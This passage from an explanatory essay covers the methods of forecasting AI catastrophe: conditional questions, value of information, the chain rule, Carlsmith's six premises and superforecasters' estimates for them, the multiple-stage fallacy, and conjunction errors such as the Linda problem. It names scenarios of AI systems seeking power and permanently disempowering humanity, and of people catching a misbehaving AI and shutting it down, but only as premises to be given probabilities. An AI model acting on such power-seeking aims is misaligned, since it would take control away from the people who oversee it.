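| Unconditional | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three conditional forecasts by the probabilities of their conditions gives 2.47%. Medians don't have to satisfy the law of total probability, so the close match is partly luck.

To find the source of disagreement, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each economist's forecasts, pooled the curves, and split the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts. The slow and moderate scenarios count as one in this analysis.

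| Source of the variance in growth forecasts to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore contributed about fifty times as much as disagreement about its progress. For the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, the two figures were 39.7% and 0.2%. These results are evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about the AI.

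Economists disagreed about how likely the rapid scenario was, with a quarter giving it a probability of 6.7% or less and another quarter at least 20%. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by roughly 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differed far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

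So the result depends on economists expecting AI to change growth only a little, and it may not carry over to catastrophe, where the median expert's estimate of the risk is five times higher under rapid progress. Another difficulty, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two economists may both say "rapid" but have different AI systems in mind. The calculation then counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, since respondents described fairly similar systems in their written explanations. They also had to leave out 11–21% of the economists' fitted curves, depending on the question, because no possible forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios would have made them coherent.

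### How much an answer would move a forecast

Conditional questions can also show which future events are worth watching. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about signs that would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For the most promising ones, they asked for the probability of extinction, P(U), the probability of the sign, P(c), and the probability of extinction if the sign appeared, P(U|c). The law of total probability then gives P(U|not c).

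Their measure, "value of information", is the average change in the extinction forecast from learning the answer:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

Here D measures the distance between a new probability *q* and an old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The score is the result divided by its largest possible value, which a question reaches only if its answer would settle whether extinction happens. A sign that is independent of extinction scores zero. A sign that would greatly change the forecast can still score low if it is very unlikely to appear.

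Applied to catastrophe instead of extinction, the measure gives different results for people whose published numbers are the same. Finding out whether AGI arrives by 2030 would reduce Ada's uncertainty about catastrophe by about 24% and Ben's by about 45%. For the expert who says 25% with early AGI and 12.5% without it, the reduction is only about 2.5%.

Eight superforecasters, whose average probability of extinction was 0.25%, scored the questions that passed a first screening. The question with the highest average score, 6.3%, asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response would do little to prevent a repeat. They thought this was 6% likely and, on average, would multiply their probability of extinction by 23 if it happened. The second-highest score, 3.6%, was for a question about AI systems shutting many people out of their bank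 accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life by 2030.

One forecaster accounts for much of that second score. They gave the scenario a 0.5% chance, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the extinction risk they forecast comes from worlds where the scenario happens first. The other seven forecasters thought the scenario was more likely and would change their forecasts much less.

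The sample was too small for any difference between individual questions to be statistically significant. As a group, though, the interview questions for 2030 scored nine times as high as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. A well-known bet on whether AI will pass a version of the Turing test before 2030 scored 0.27%. The gap isn't surprising, because website users choose questions for other reasons.

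Even good questions may resolve little of a disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related study with two groups, one worried about AI and one skeptical, whose forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers expected the answer to one of their best short-term questions to narrow that gap by about one percentage point.

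### Learning that something happened and making it happen

A forecaster can read the question "If governments pause AI development, how likely is a catastrophe?" evidentially, as how likely a catastrophe is after learning that governments had imposed a pause, or causally, as how likely a catastrophe would be if somebody brought a pause about. P(B|A) answers the evidential question, but anyone deciding on a policy needs the answer to the causal one.

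The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether AI will start to look dangerous, but thinks governments would be much more likely to act if it did.

| | AI looks dangerous | AI looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments impose a pause | 80% | 10% |
| Catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe with a pause | 20% | 2.5% |

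A pause halves the risk in both columns. But AI looks dangerous and governments impose a pause in 24% of all cases (80% of 30%), while AI looks safe and they impose one in only 7%. Learning of a pause would therefore mostly be evidence that AI looks dangerous, and the forecaster's probability of catastrophe would then be about 16%, compared with about 8% if there were no pause. If governments instead decided by tossing a coin, the probability would be about 8% after a pause and 16% without one.

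Survey questions seldom make clear whether to treat a condition as evidence or as a cause. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, did not require the links in their trees to be causal. Superforecasters thought extinction somewhat less likely if no well-aligned AGI existed by 2070, perhaps because that would suggest that there was no AGI of any kind. That makes sense if the condition is treated as evidence, but it would be a mistake to conclude that preventing anyone from aligning AGI would make people safer.

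Karger and colleagues used both readings. When they asked how six policies would affect the economy, they told respondents to judge each policy in isolation and to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt it. That instruction matters for a universal basic income, which some respondents thought would become inevitable under rapid AI progress. Learning that the US had adopted one might then be a reason to expect faster growth, even though the median economist thought the policy itself would have no effect on growth.

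The comparison between scenarios is harder to interpret. Economists expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 59.2% after slow progress. The summary attributes this gap, about 10 million jobs, to AI. But according to a footnote, worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect.

Conditional prediction markets have the same weakness. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a catastrophe or next year's growth, and get their money back if the condition doesn't occur. They can win or lose money only if it does occur, so the price should approach the evidential P(B|A). In the pause example, a government that compared the two prices would see 16% with a pause and 8% without, and would reject a policy that halves the risk. Conditional pairs on Metaculus, which ask for a forecast under each answer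 to another question, also have this weakness.

The objection doesn't apply when traders already have all the information the government will use to judge the danger. They then learn nothing new about the danger from its decision, and the two readings agree. Deciding by lottery would also work if bets counted only when the lottery made the decision, but few governments would leave a pause in AI development to chance. A survey can ask the causal question directly, as Karger and colleagues did, but nobody can ever score the whole answer because only one of the two policies happens.

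### How well people judge conditional probabilities

All of this assumes that people can answer conditional questions sensibly, which research supports only to a limited extent. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking how two variables are related. Asking for a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they move together, was more accurate than the other five methods. Conditional probability was among the worst in those experiments, according to training slides by Werner, Hanea and Morales. The slides give this example: if Y turns out to be above your median, what is the probability that X is above your median too?

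That doesn't settle the matter for AI forecasts. Measuring accuracy requires variables whose true relationship is known, and nobody knows the true relationship between AGI and catastrophe. Correlation also suits quantities, such as the dates of AGI and superintelligence, better than events that either happen or don't. If AGI by 2030 has a probability of 60% and catastrophe has a probability of 20%, their correlation must be between about −0.61 and 0.41. An expert who was certain that catastrophe required AGI by 2030 would have to answer 0.41, which hardly anyone would guess.

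Asking directly for a joint probability can also produce incoherent answers. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* describes an experiment in which 39 people estimated the probability of each of two events and of both happening. In 56% of trials, their three numbers were incoherent, meaning they could not all be right. The rate was 62% when the question about both events came first and 51% when it came last, so it seems better to ask about the separate events first.

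Direct comparisons are scarce. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that most psychological studies don't ask for a joint probability, only whether one event is more likely than two together. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues tested whether the format of information and questions affects people's estimates of marginal, conditional and joint probabilities in *In What Sense is P(A\|B) P(B) = P(A,B)?*. They expected people who had learned a distribution in one format to have trouble judging it in another. If that is right, the best question may depend on how a forecaster already thinks about AI. Someone who reasons in scenarios may find "if AGI arrives by 2030" more natural than someone who thinks mainly about dates would.

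The errors may partly cancel out across people. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports experiments in which average judgments obeyed the rules of probability once random noise had canceled out. That is encouraging for a panel's combined forecast but doesn't help a reader who wants to know what one expert believes.

The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study often struggled at first to give coherent conditional forecasts, despite plenty of practice with probabilities. Their answers implied that a sign (c) and extinction (U) together were more likely than extinction alone. The survey software checked whether P(c) × P(U|c) exceeded P(U) and, if it did, prompted them to revise. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are, and most studies of forecasting accuracy cover events no more than two years ahead.

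McCaslin and colleagues also tried a format that takes far more work than asking about one sign. Seven of the superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 ways that four signs could turn out, and a probability of extinction in each case. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, and each person could see the overall extinction risk that their answers implied. Since the main survey several months earlier, one person's overall probability of extinction had risen from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had kept theirs. The researchers could not tell whether the two had changed their minds because of news about AI or because they had worked through the scenarios.

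## Multiplying the steps of an argument and adding up the routes

A forecaster who answers conditional questions can chain the answers together. The example expert's 14.7% for early AGI, a fast takeoff and a catastrophe is a chain of three: 60% for AGI by 2030, 70% for a fast takeoff given early AGI, and 35% for a catastrophe given both. The general form is the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

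The multiplication rule is exact for any events in any order, as long as each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%, so adding ten points to every step roughly doubles the result.

If the same figures are unconditional, their product can be higher or lower than the chance that all six events happen. Only the Fréchet bounds on that chance are certain. They are 40% and 90% if each event has a 90% chance, and 0% and 80% if each has an 80% chance.

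Some arguments list routes to a catastrophe instead of steps, and any one route is enough. Five routes at 10% each give a 50% chance of at least one if no two can happen together, 41% if they are independent, and 10% if they always happen together. The chain rule gives the exact answer here too. The chance of avoiding every route is the chance of avoiding the first, times the chance of avoiding the second given that the first didn't happen, and so on. Subtracting that product from 100% gives the chance of at least one.

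### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) applied the chain rule to AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report concerns APS systems, which he defines as AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it carry them out. He divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

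The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the premises, and they made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives both sets of estimates, with the running product of the probabilities through each premise.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
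|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
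| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5% and called it unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% each would be enough to pass 10%, but so would many other changes, and a reader can't tell which he had in mind.

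Carlsmith's 5% is also a lower bound on the risk he was estimating, because AI could seize power even if not all six premises were true. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to build one. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

To check whether the number of steps mattered, he also wrote a version with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to a catastrophe given both. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the table because it doesn't assume strong incentives. Combined with the 80% for strong incentives, these figures imply a 15% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build if those incentives were absent.

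The three-premise product is 4.6%, which is slightly too low. Every scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should come to at least the six-premise figure of 5.1%. The gap is well within his rounding, but it arose even though he had tried to keep the two versions consistent. Most people who break down an argument don't write a second version to check the first.

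### Chained and direct answers

The superforecasters' overall forecast was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians. The product of several medians need not match the median of the forecasters' own products, so this gap doesn't show that multiplying makes people's estimates too low. In the first round, when the forecasters worked alone, the gap was reversed, with multiplied medians giving 0.9% and a median overall forecast of 0.3%.

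The individual answers from that round are better evidence. Of the 21 forecasters, 17 gave all the numbers needed for a comparison. For 13 of them, the overall forecast equals the product of their probabilities for the six premises, apart from rounding. These forecasters probably multiplied their answers instead of judging the conclusion separately, so we can't tell from their numbers whether a direct judgement would have differed.

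The other four gave these answers:

| Product of the six premises | Overall forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

The forecaster in the first row gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. These look like four answers to nearly the same unconditional question. Someone who gives a disaster a 7% chance and disempowerment a 5% chance should put disempowerment *given* the disaster at about 70%. If the forecaster was answering unconditionally, their overall 5% is a better guide to what they believed than the product.

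Good Judgment added a question on whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a very different number from a direct estimate, and in which direction. The published table of forecasts has no column for the answers, which would settle the matter.

The breakdown was more useful for showing where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed, which can't be seen from their overall forecasts of 5% and 1%. The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith on the first three premises together, but he was about fifty times as pessimistic as they were on the last three. So they mostly accepted that people would have reason to build dangerous systems, and doubted that the systems would then do enormous damage and take over. Some of the gap was over ethics rather than forecasting, since Carlsmith regards the last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, as largely an ethical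 matter.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% for all six. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

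Yudkowsky describes three errors. People judge later stages without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened. They leave out other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product. To match the markets, Silver would have needed roughly 90% and 80% for the two remaining stages, which would have sounded overconfident.

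*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference page on the subject, accepts that Silver's overall 2% may still have been reasonable. If the last two stages were 74% likely given the first four, an overall 2% implies a 2.7% chance of passing the first four, or about 40% for each. Silver would then have been too optimistic about the early stages and too pessimistic about the late ones. Trump's win can't show whether 2% was the right forecast in 2015, but the jump in the odds is good evidence that 50% was wrong for the late stages.

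Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each of his estimates assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, as stated in a footnote. He had also deliberately left out alternative routes because he thought they were far less likely than the main one.

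It is hard to estimate a step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post calculated that Kaufman's estimates gave the freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to consider explanations like this for about thirty steps. He agrees that this is a weakness of the method.

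But Kaufman still thinks the method is better than guessing the overall probability directly. Businesses often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who pass each step, and he says this works much better than a single guess. The comparison is limited, because a business can count how many people pass each step and nobody can do that for AI takeovers. He also points out that two examples of failure don't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. That seems right, and neither side has collected the cases that would settle the question.

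A more recent dispute concerns a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five ways in which people might escape:

| Way of escaping, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
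| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% |
| People catch it misbehaving and shut it down | 60% |
| It isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this calculation makes all three errors Yudkowsky describes. Bentham's Bulldog answers that each figure already assumes the earlier escapes have failed, and that people can just as easily err by forgetting to multiply.

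The reply is correct about the formula, but the 70% for better methods is hard to reconcile with it. If ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is difficult, so better methods would be less likely to work too. Setting the third and fourth escapes at 50% each would raise the total to 5.4%.

The list also omits the possibility that people deliberately misuse AI with terrible results. According to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog gives this an 8% chance, compared with 2.6% for the listed route. If misuse of this kind counts as doom, his total p(doom) is between 8% and 10.6%, depending on how much the two routes overlap, and the 2.6% figure leaves out most of it.

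### Whether catastrophe needs many failures or one

Lists of routes can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one, and few people would object to 5% for any of them. In a similar example from Harms, if humanity had a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given survival so far, the chance of a catastrophe would be 63%. A forecaster who chose 99% for a year like 2093 only because it sounded safe would reach this alarming total without any evidence about that year.

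Kaufman gives a simple check for adding up routes. Forecasts of 50% for war, 50% for war with Russia and 50% for war with China are coherent only if every war would be against both countries. Otherwise, the probability of war must be higher than 50%.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the model in Carlsmith's report, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, with Soares's view that any one of several conditions could cause it. Any event can be described either way, since a catastrophe that needs six things to go wrong is averted if any one of them goes right. But the choice of description affects the estimate of a forecaster who tends towards middling probabilities. Assigning 50% to each condition gives a 1.6% risk if catastrophe requires all six, and a 98.4% risk if survival requires all six.

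Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, accepted the three-premise version for comparison and assigned its premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low. His remedy was to write a second list, of what humanity needs to survive, and reconcile it with the first.

Carlsmith replied that such a list works only if survival requires everything on it. For example, there is surely some chance of surviving even if AGI comes within twenty years, or of a mediocre research community solving an easy version of the problem. He also argued that some outcomes do require many things to happen. It is very unlikely that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and listing the parts separately is the right way to see why.

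They agreed about one cause of error. If the first few stages of a detailed prediction come true, the forecaster probably understood something, so the later stages become more credible. Carlsmith suggested making such common causes into separate premises by asking whether takeoff is fast, whether civilization is generally incompetent, and whether Yudkowsky is right about most things. A forecaster could then estimate the risk with and without each factor, as in the conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues.

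Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly objects that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding a catastrophe instead of reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Soares's figures illustrate the difference. He leaves a 23% chance of escaping this kind of catastrophe by 2070, and 15 of those 23 points come from APS systems not being feasible by then. A forecast for 2070 counts those worlds as successes, although the danger may only have moved to a later date. Soares does think that humanity's odds would be much better if AGI arrived after 2070, so in his view a delay would help without making humanity safe.

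How much the missing routes matter is partly a factual question. Carlsmith doubts that half of the risk comes from scenarios outside his premises. If half did, his 5% would become 10%, still far below Soares's 77%. So most of their disagreement is about how likely the premises are, particularly how hard alignment will be, and choosing one format over the other can't settle that.

### Uncertainty about each step

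A 2022 essay submitted to a contest run by the charitable Future Fund argues for "dissolving" AI risk. It builds on Carlsmith's premises and starts from how unsure people are about each step. It concludes that the risk from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Suppose catastrophe requires three steps. A forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and that knowing one step's probability would give no information about the others. There are then eight equally likely combinations of probabilities.

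| Steps with a 90% probability | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as multiplying three steps of 50%. But the risk is below that average in seven of the eight combinations, because a single low step is enough to make the product low. The essay is right that such a forecaster should expect to be in a low-risk world, and that finding out which kind of world we are in could be very valuable.

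The objection is to its headline figure of 1.6%, which is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying values and taking a root instead of adding and dividing. In the example, the geometric mean of the eight risks is 2.7%, but the forecaster's probability of catastrophe is 12.5%, by the law of total probability. Among a thousand worlds like these, a catastrophe would happen in about 125, mostly in the few high-risk ones. Some forecasters use geometric means to pool several people's estimates of the same event, but that is a different task from averaging over the possibilities that one person considers.

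Another difficulty is that the method assumes the uncertainties are unrelated. The essay combined 42 people's survey answers step by step, so one simulated case might take its alignment estimate from an optimist and its estimate of human resistance from a pessimist. If the steps share a cause, such as how hard it is to control any system smarter than people, they may all be high or all low. In the example, the risk would then be either 72.9% or 0.1%, with even odds, and the average would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%, even though the forecaster would still give 50% for each step.

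### An estimate built from eleven claims

In June 2025, a blogger tried to calculate a p(doom) from a list by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Shapira's list has eleven claims, and anybody who rejects doom is supposed to accept at least one. The blogger left out one claim as a repeat and another as irrelevant, and gave probabilities for the other nine.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
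| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| People would catch and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| Researchers can align superintelligence | 20% |
| Aligned superintelligence brings peace | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% |

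Multiplying together the chances that each of the nine claims is false gives a risk of 3.7%. The blogger was right not to do this, because the claims don't form a single chain. Whether aligned superintelligence brings peace matters only if somebody aligns it, and whether unaligned superintelligence would spare us matters only if nobody does. Putting those two claims on separate branches gives a risk of 19%. The risk rises to about 31% if there is also a 20% chance that AI fails to bring peace even when it turns out morally good, stays under human control, or is harmless by default. The blogger's flowchart gives 30.63%. The same nine numbers can give a risk from about 4% to 31%, depending on how the claims are combined.

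Some of the numbers also overlap. The 50% for AI not trying to conquer the universe includes 40% for AGI being aligned with human interests by default, but an earlier step already excludes worlds where intelligence brings moral goodness. If morally good AI would count as aligned, and the 40% was an overall estimate, 30 of those 40 points belong to the excluded worlds. The chance of alignment by default in the remaining worlds would then be about 14% (10 divided by 70), which would raise the 31% to 38%.

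The blogger then made the largest change, multiplying the 30.63% by three "Bayes factors", which measure how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. The factors were 0.75 for humanity's record of surviving predicted dooms, 0.2 for superforecasters' low forecasts, and 0.6 for the apparent calm of AI developers and governments. The result was 2.76%.

Bayes factors apply to odds, not to probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by the three factors gives about 0.04 to 1, or 3.8%. The error is small here but would be much larger for someone who started out more worried. For a starting probability of 95%, the blogger's method gives 8.6%, and the correct one gives 63%.

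Multiplying the factors also requires each one to reflect only what its evidence adds to the others, much as the chain rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on the earlier steps. Superforecasters probably had humanity's record of survival in mind when forecasting, so the first two factors may count the same evidence twice. Using the superforecasters' factor alone would give 8%.

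The blogger describes the 2.76% as the chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040, but only the first claim, that AGI arrives by 2040, has a date. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate is for AGI by 2040 followed by doom at any time, and the chance of doom by 2040 could be much lower.

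## Conjunction and disjunction errors in stated probabilities

No calculation can recover a forecaster's joint belief from probabilities that contradict one another. The simplest contradiction is the conjunction error, rating "A and B" as more likely than A. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an AI catastrophe before 2100, and 15% to AGI by 2030 followed by an AI catastrophe before 2100. The second event can't happen without the first, so she can't coherently give it a higher probability. The disjunction error is rating "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts, such as giving 10% to a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control but 15% to one from loss of control.

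Both errors break the Fréchet bounds, and a forecaster who bet at her own odds would lose money whatever happened. A trader could pay her $10 for a bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and charge her $15 for one that pays $100 if there is both early AGI and a catastrophe. She can win her bet only if there is a catastrophe, in which case she owes the trader $100, so she always loses at least $5.

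Often readers make the mistake instead, as when people merged one forecaster's 2033 date for AGI with her one in four chance of catastrophe. Readers can also see errors that aren't there. The example expert gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe before 2100, and a 35% chance if AGI arrives by 2030 and takeoff is fast. Anyone who overlooks the "if" would accuse her of a conjunction error, but her probability for all three events is only 14.7%. Two numbers contradict each other only if they use the same definitions, dates and conditions, and the forecaster held both views at the same time.

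### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a description of a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Among doctoral students in decision science, 85% made the same error.

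Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a statement fits the description of Linda. She seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although there must be at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers. When they replaced the description with only "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

They then tried to make the relation between the two statements harder to miss:

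| How students compared the two statements | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Choosing the more probable one | 85% |
| Rating the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rating each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 57% |
| Choosing which one to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rating each, after several statistics courses | 36% |

Knowing the subject didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians which symptoms a patient with a given illness would probably have. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians who could compare the two options ranked the rare symptom plus a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. When a separate group of 24 physicians were shown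 their own errors, they were surprised and dismayed, and did not defend their answers.

### The invasion of Poland

Forecasts of world events are closer to forecasts about AI. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul how likely various events were in 1983. Most of the conference participants were professional analysts. Some respondents judged an event alone, and others judged it together with a possible cause. The averages below are geometric means.

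| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Added cause | Event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

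The forecasters who read about Poland gave the combination more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave to a break in relations for any reason.

No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, since nobody judged both versions. The people who read about Poland may also have learned from the question a plausible way for relations to break down that the others had not thought of, which would make their higher probability reasonable. But then the error lies with the others, who must have underestimated the chance of a break by leaving out one of its main causes.

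Tversky and Kahneman also suggest that people find it easier to judge the chance of a diplomatic break if Russia invades Poland than the chance that both will happen, and that the first, higher probability then raises their estimate of the second.

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* may show readers a route to catastrophe they had overlooked, which is a good reason to think catastrophe more likely. Added details may also make the scenario more convincing, but they can't make it more probable, and the scenario can't be more likely than catastrophe overall.

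### Long chains and lists of parts

People also misjudge the probability of compound events in ways that violate no bound. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probabilities of its individual events. They therefore overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

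For example, if 90% of the balls in a bag are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, with each ball put back before the next draw, is 48%. Someone whose estimate stays too close to 90% would rather bet on this than on a coin toss. If only 10% of the balls are red, the chance of drawing at least one red ball in seven draws is 52%, but someone whose estimate stays too close to 10% would rather bet on the coin.

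A person who put the probability of the seven red draws at 70% would be far too high, even though 70% is within the Fréchet bounds for seven events at 90% each. Coherence is therefore a weak test. If people judge AI risk in the same way, they will overestimate the probability of a long chain of steps to catastrophe when they judge the chain as a whole, and underestimate the probability that at least one of many separate routes leads there. People who instead estimate each stage and multiply can make the opposite error, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, and put the probability of the chain too low.

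Listing the parts of an event tends to raise the total probability people assign to it, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. They asked another group the same question about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. These include all the "ing" words, but the median answer was only 4.7. Adding separate estimates for the "ing" words and the remaining "n" words would presumably have given a total of at least 13.4, nearly three times the estimate for the whole category.

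Merely mentioning the parts of an event can raise the probability people give it. In another comparison, students rated the probability that Linda was a bank teller at 3.3 out of 9. Other students rated the probability that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist at 3.9, though the two statements mean the same thing.

A survey that asks separately about AI catastrophes from engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, war and loss of control may therefore produce a higher total than one that asks about AI catastrophe in general. People answering the separate questions consider routes they would have forgotten, but they also have several small probabilities to overestimate instead of one, so the higher total isn't necessarily more accurate. A total above the general forecast isn't necessarily incoherent, because the routes can overlap.

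### What the errors might mean instead

Critics have offered three main explanations that make these errors look less irrational. The first is that people understood the question differently. A student might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", or take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "informative".

Tversky and Kahneman tested several of these readings. Of 62 physicians, 60 said they had read a symptom as one of those the patient had, not the only one. In another test, students bet on a sequence and could win $25 if it appeared in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one. The instructions didn't mention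 probability, so a misreading of "probable" can't explain the result.

Misreadings may still matter outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman grant that "feminist bank teller" would be a good answer to the question of what Linda is up to these days, because it tells the listener more with little loss of accuracy. When a podcast guest describes how an AI takeover might go, listeners can't be sure whether the guest is giving the most likely story or the most informative one.

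The second explanation is that people reason badly about the probability of a single case but well about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman found strong evidence for this themselves. They told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia, then asked how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The table shows the share of students who gave a higher figure for the second question:

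| | Answers as percentages | Answers as a number out of 100 men |
|---|---|---|
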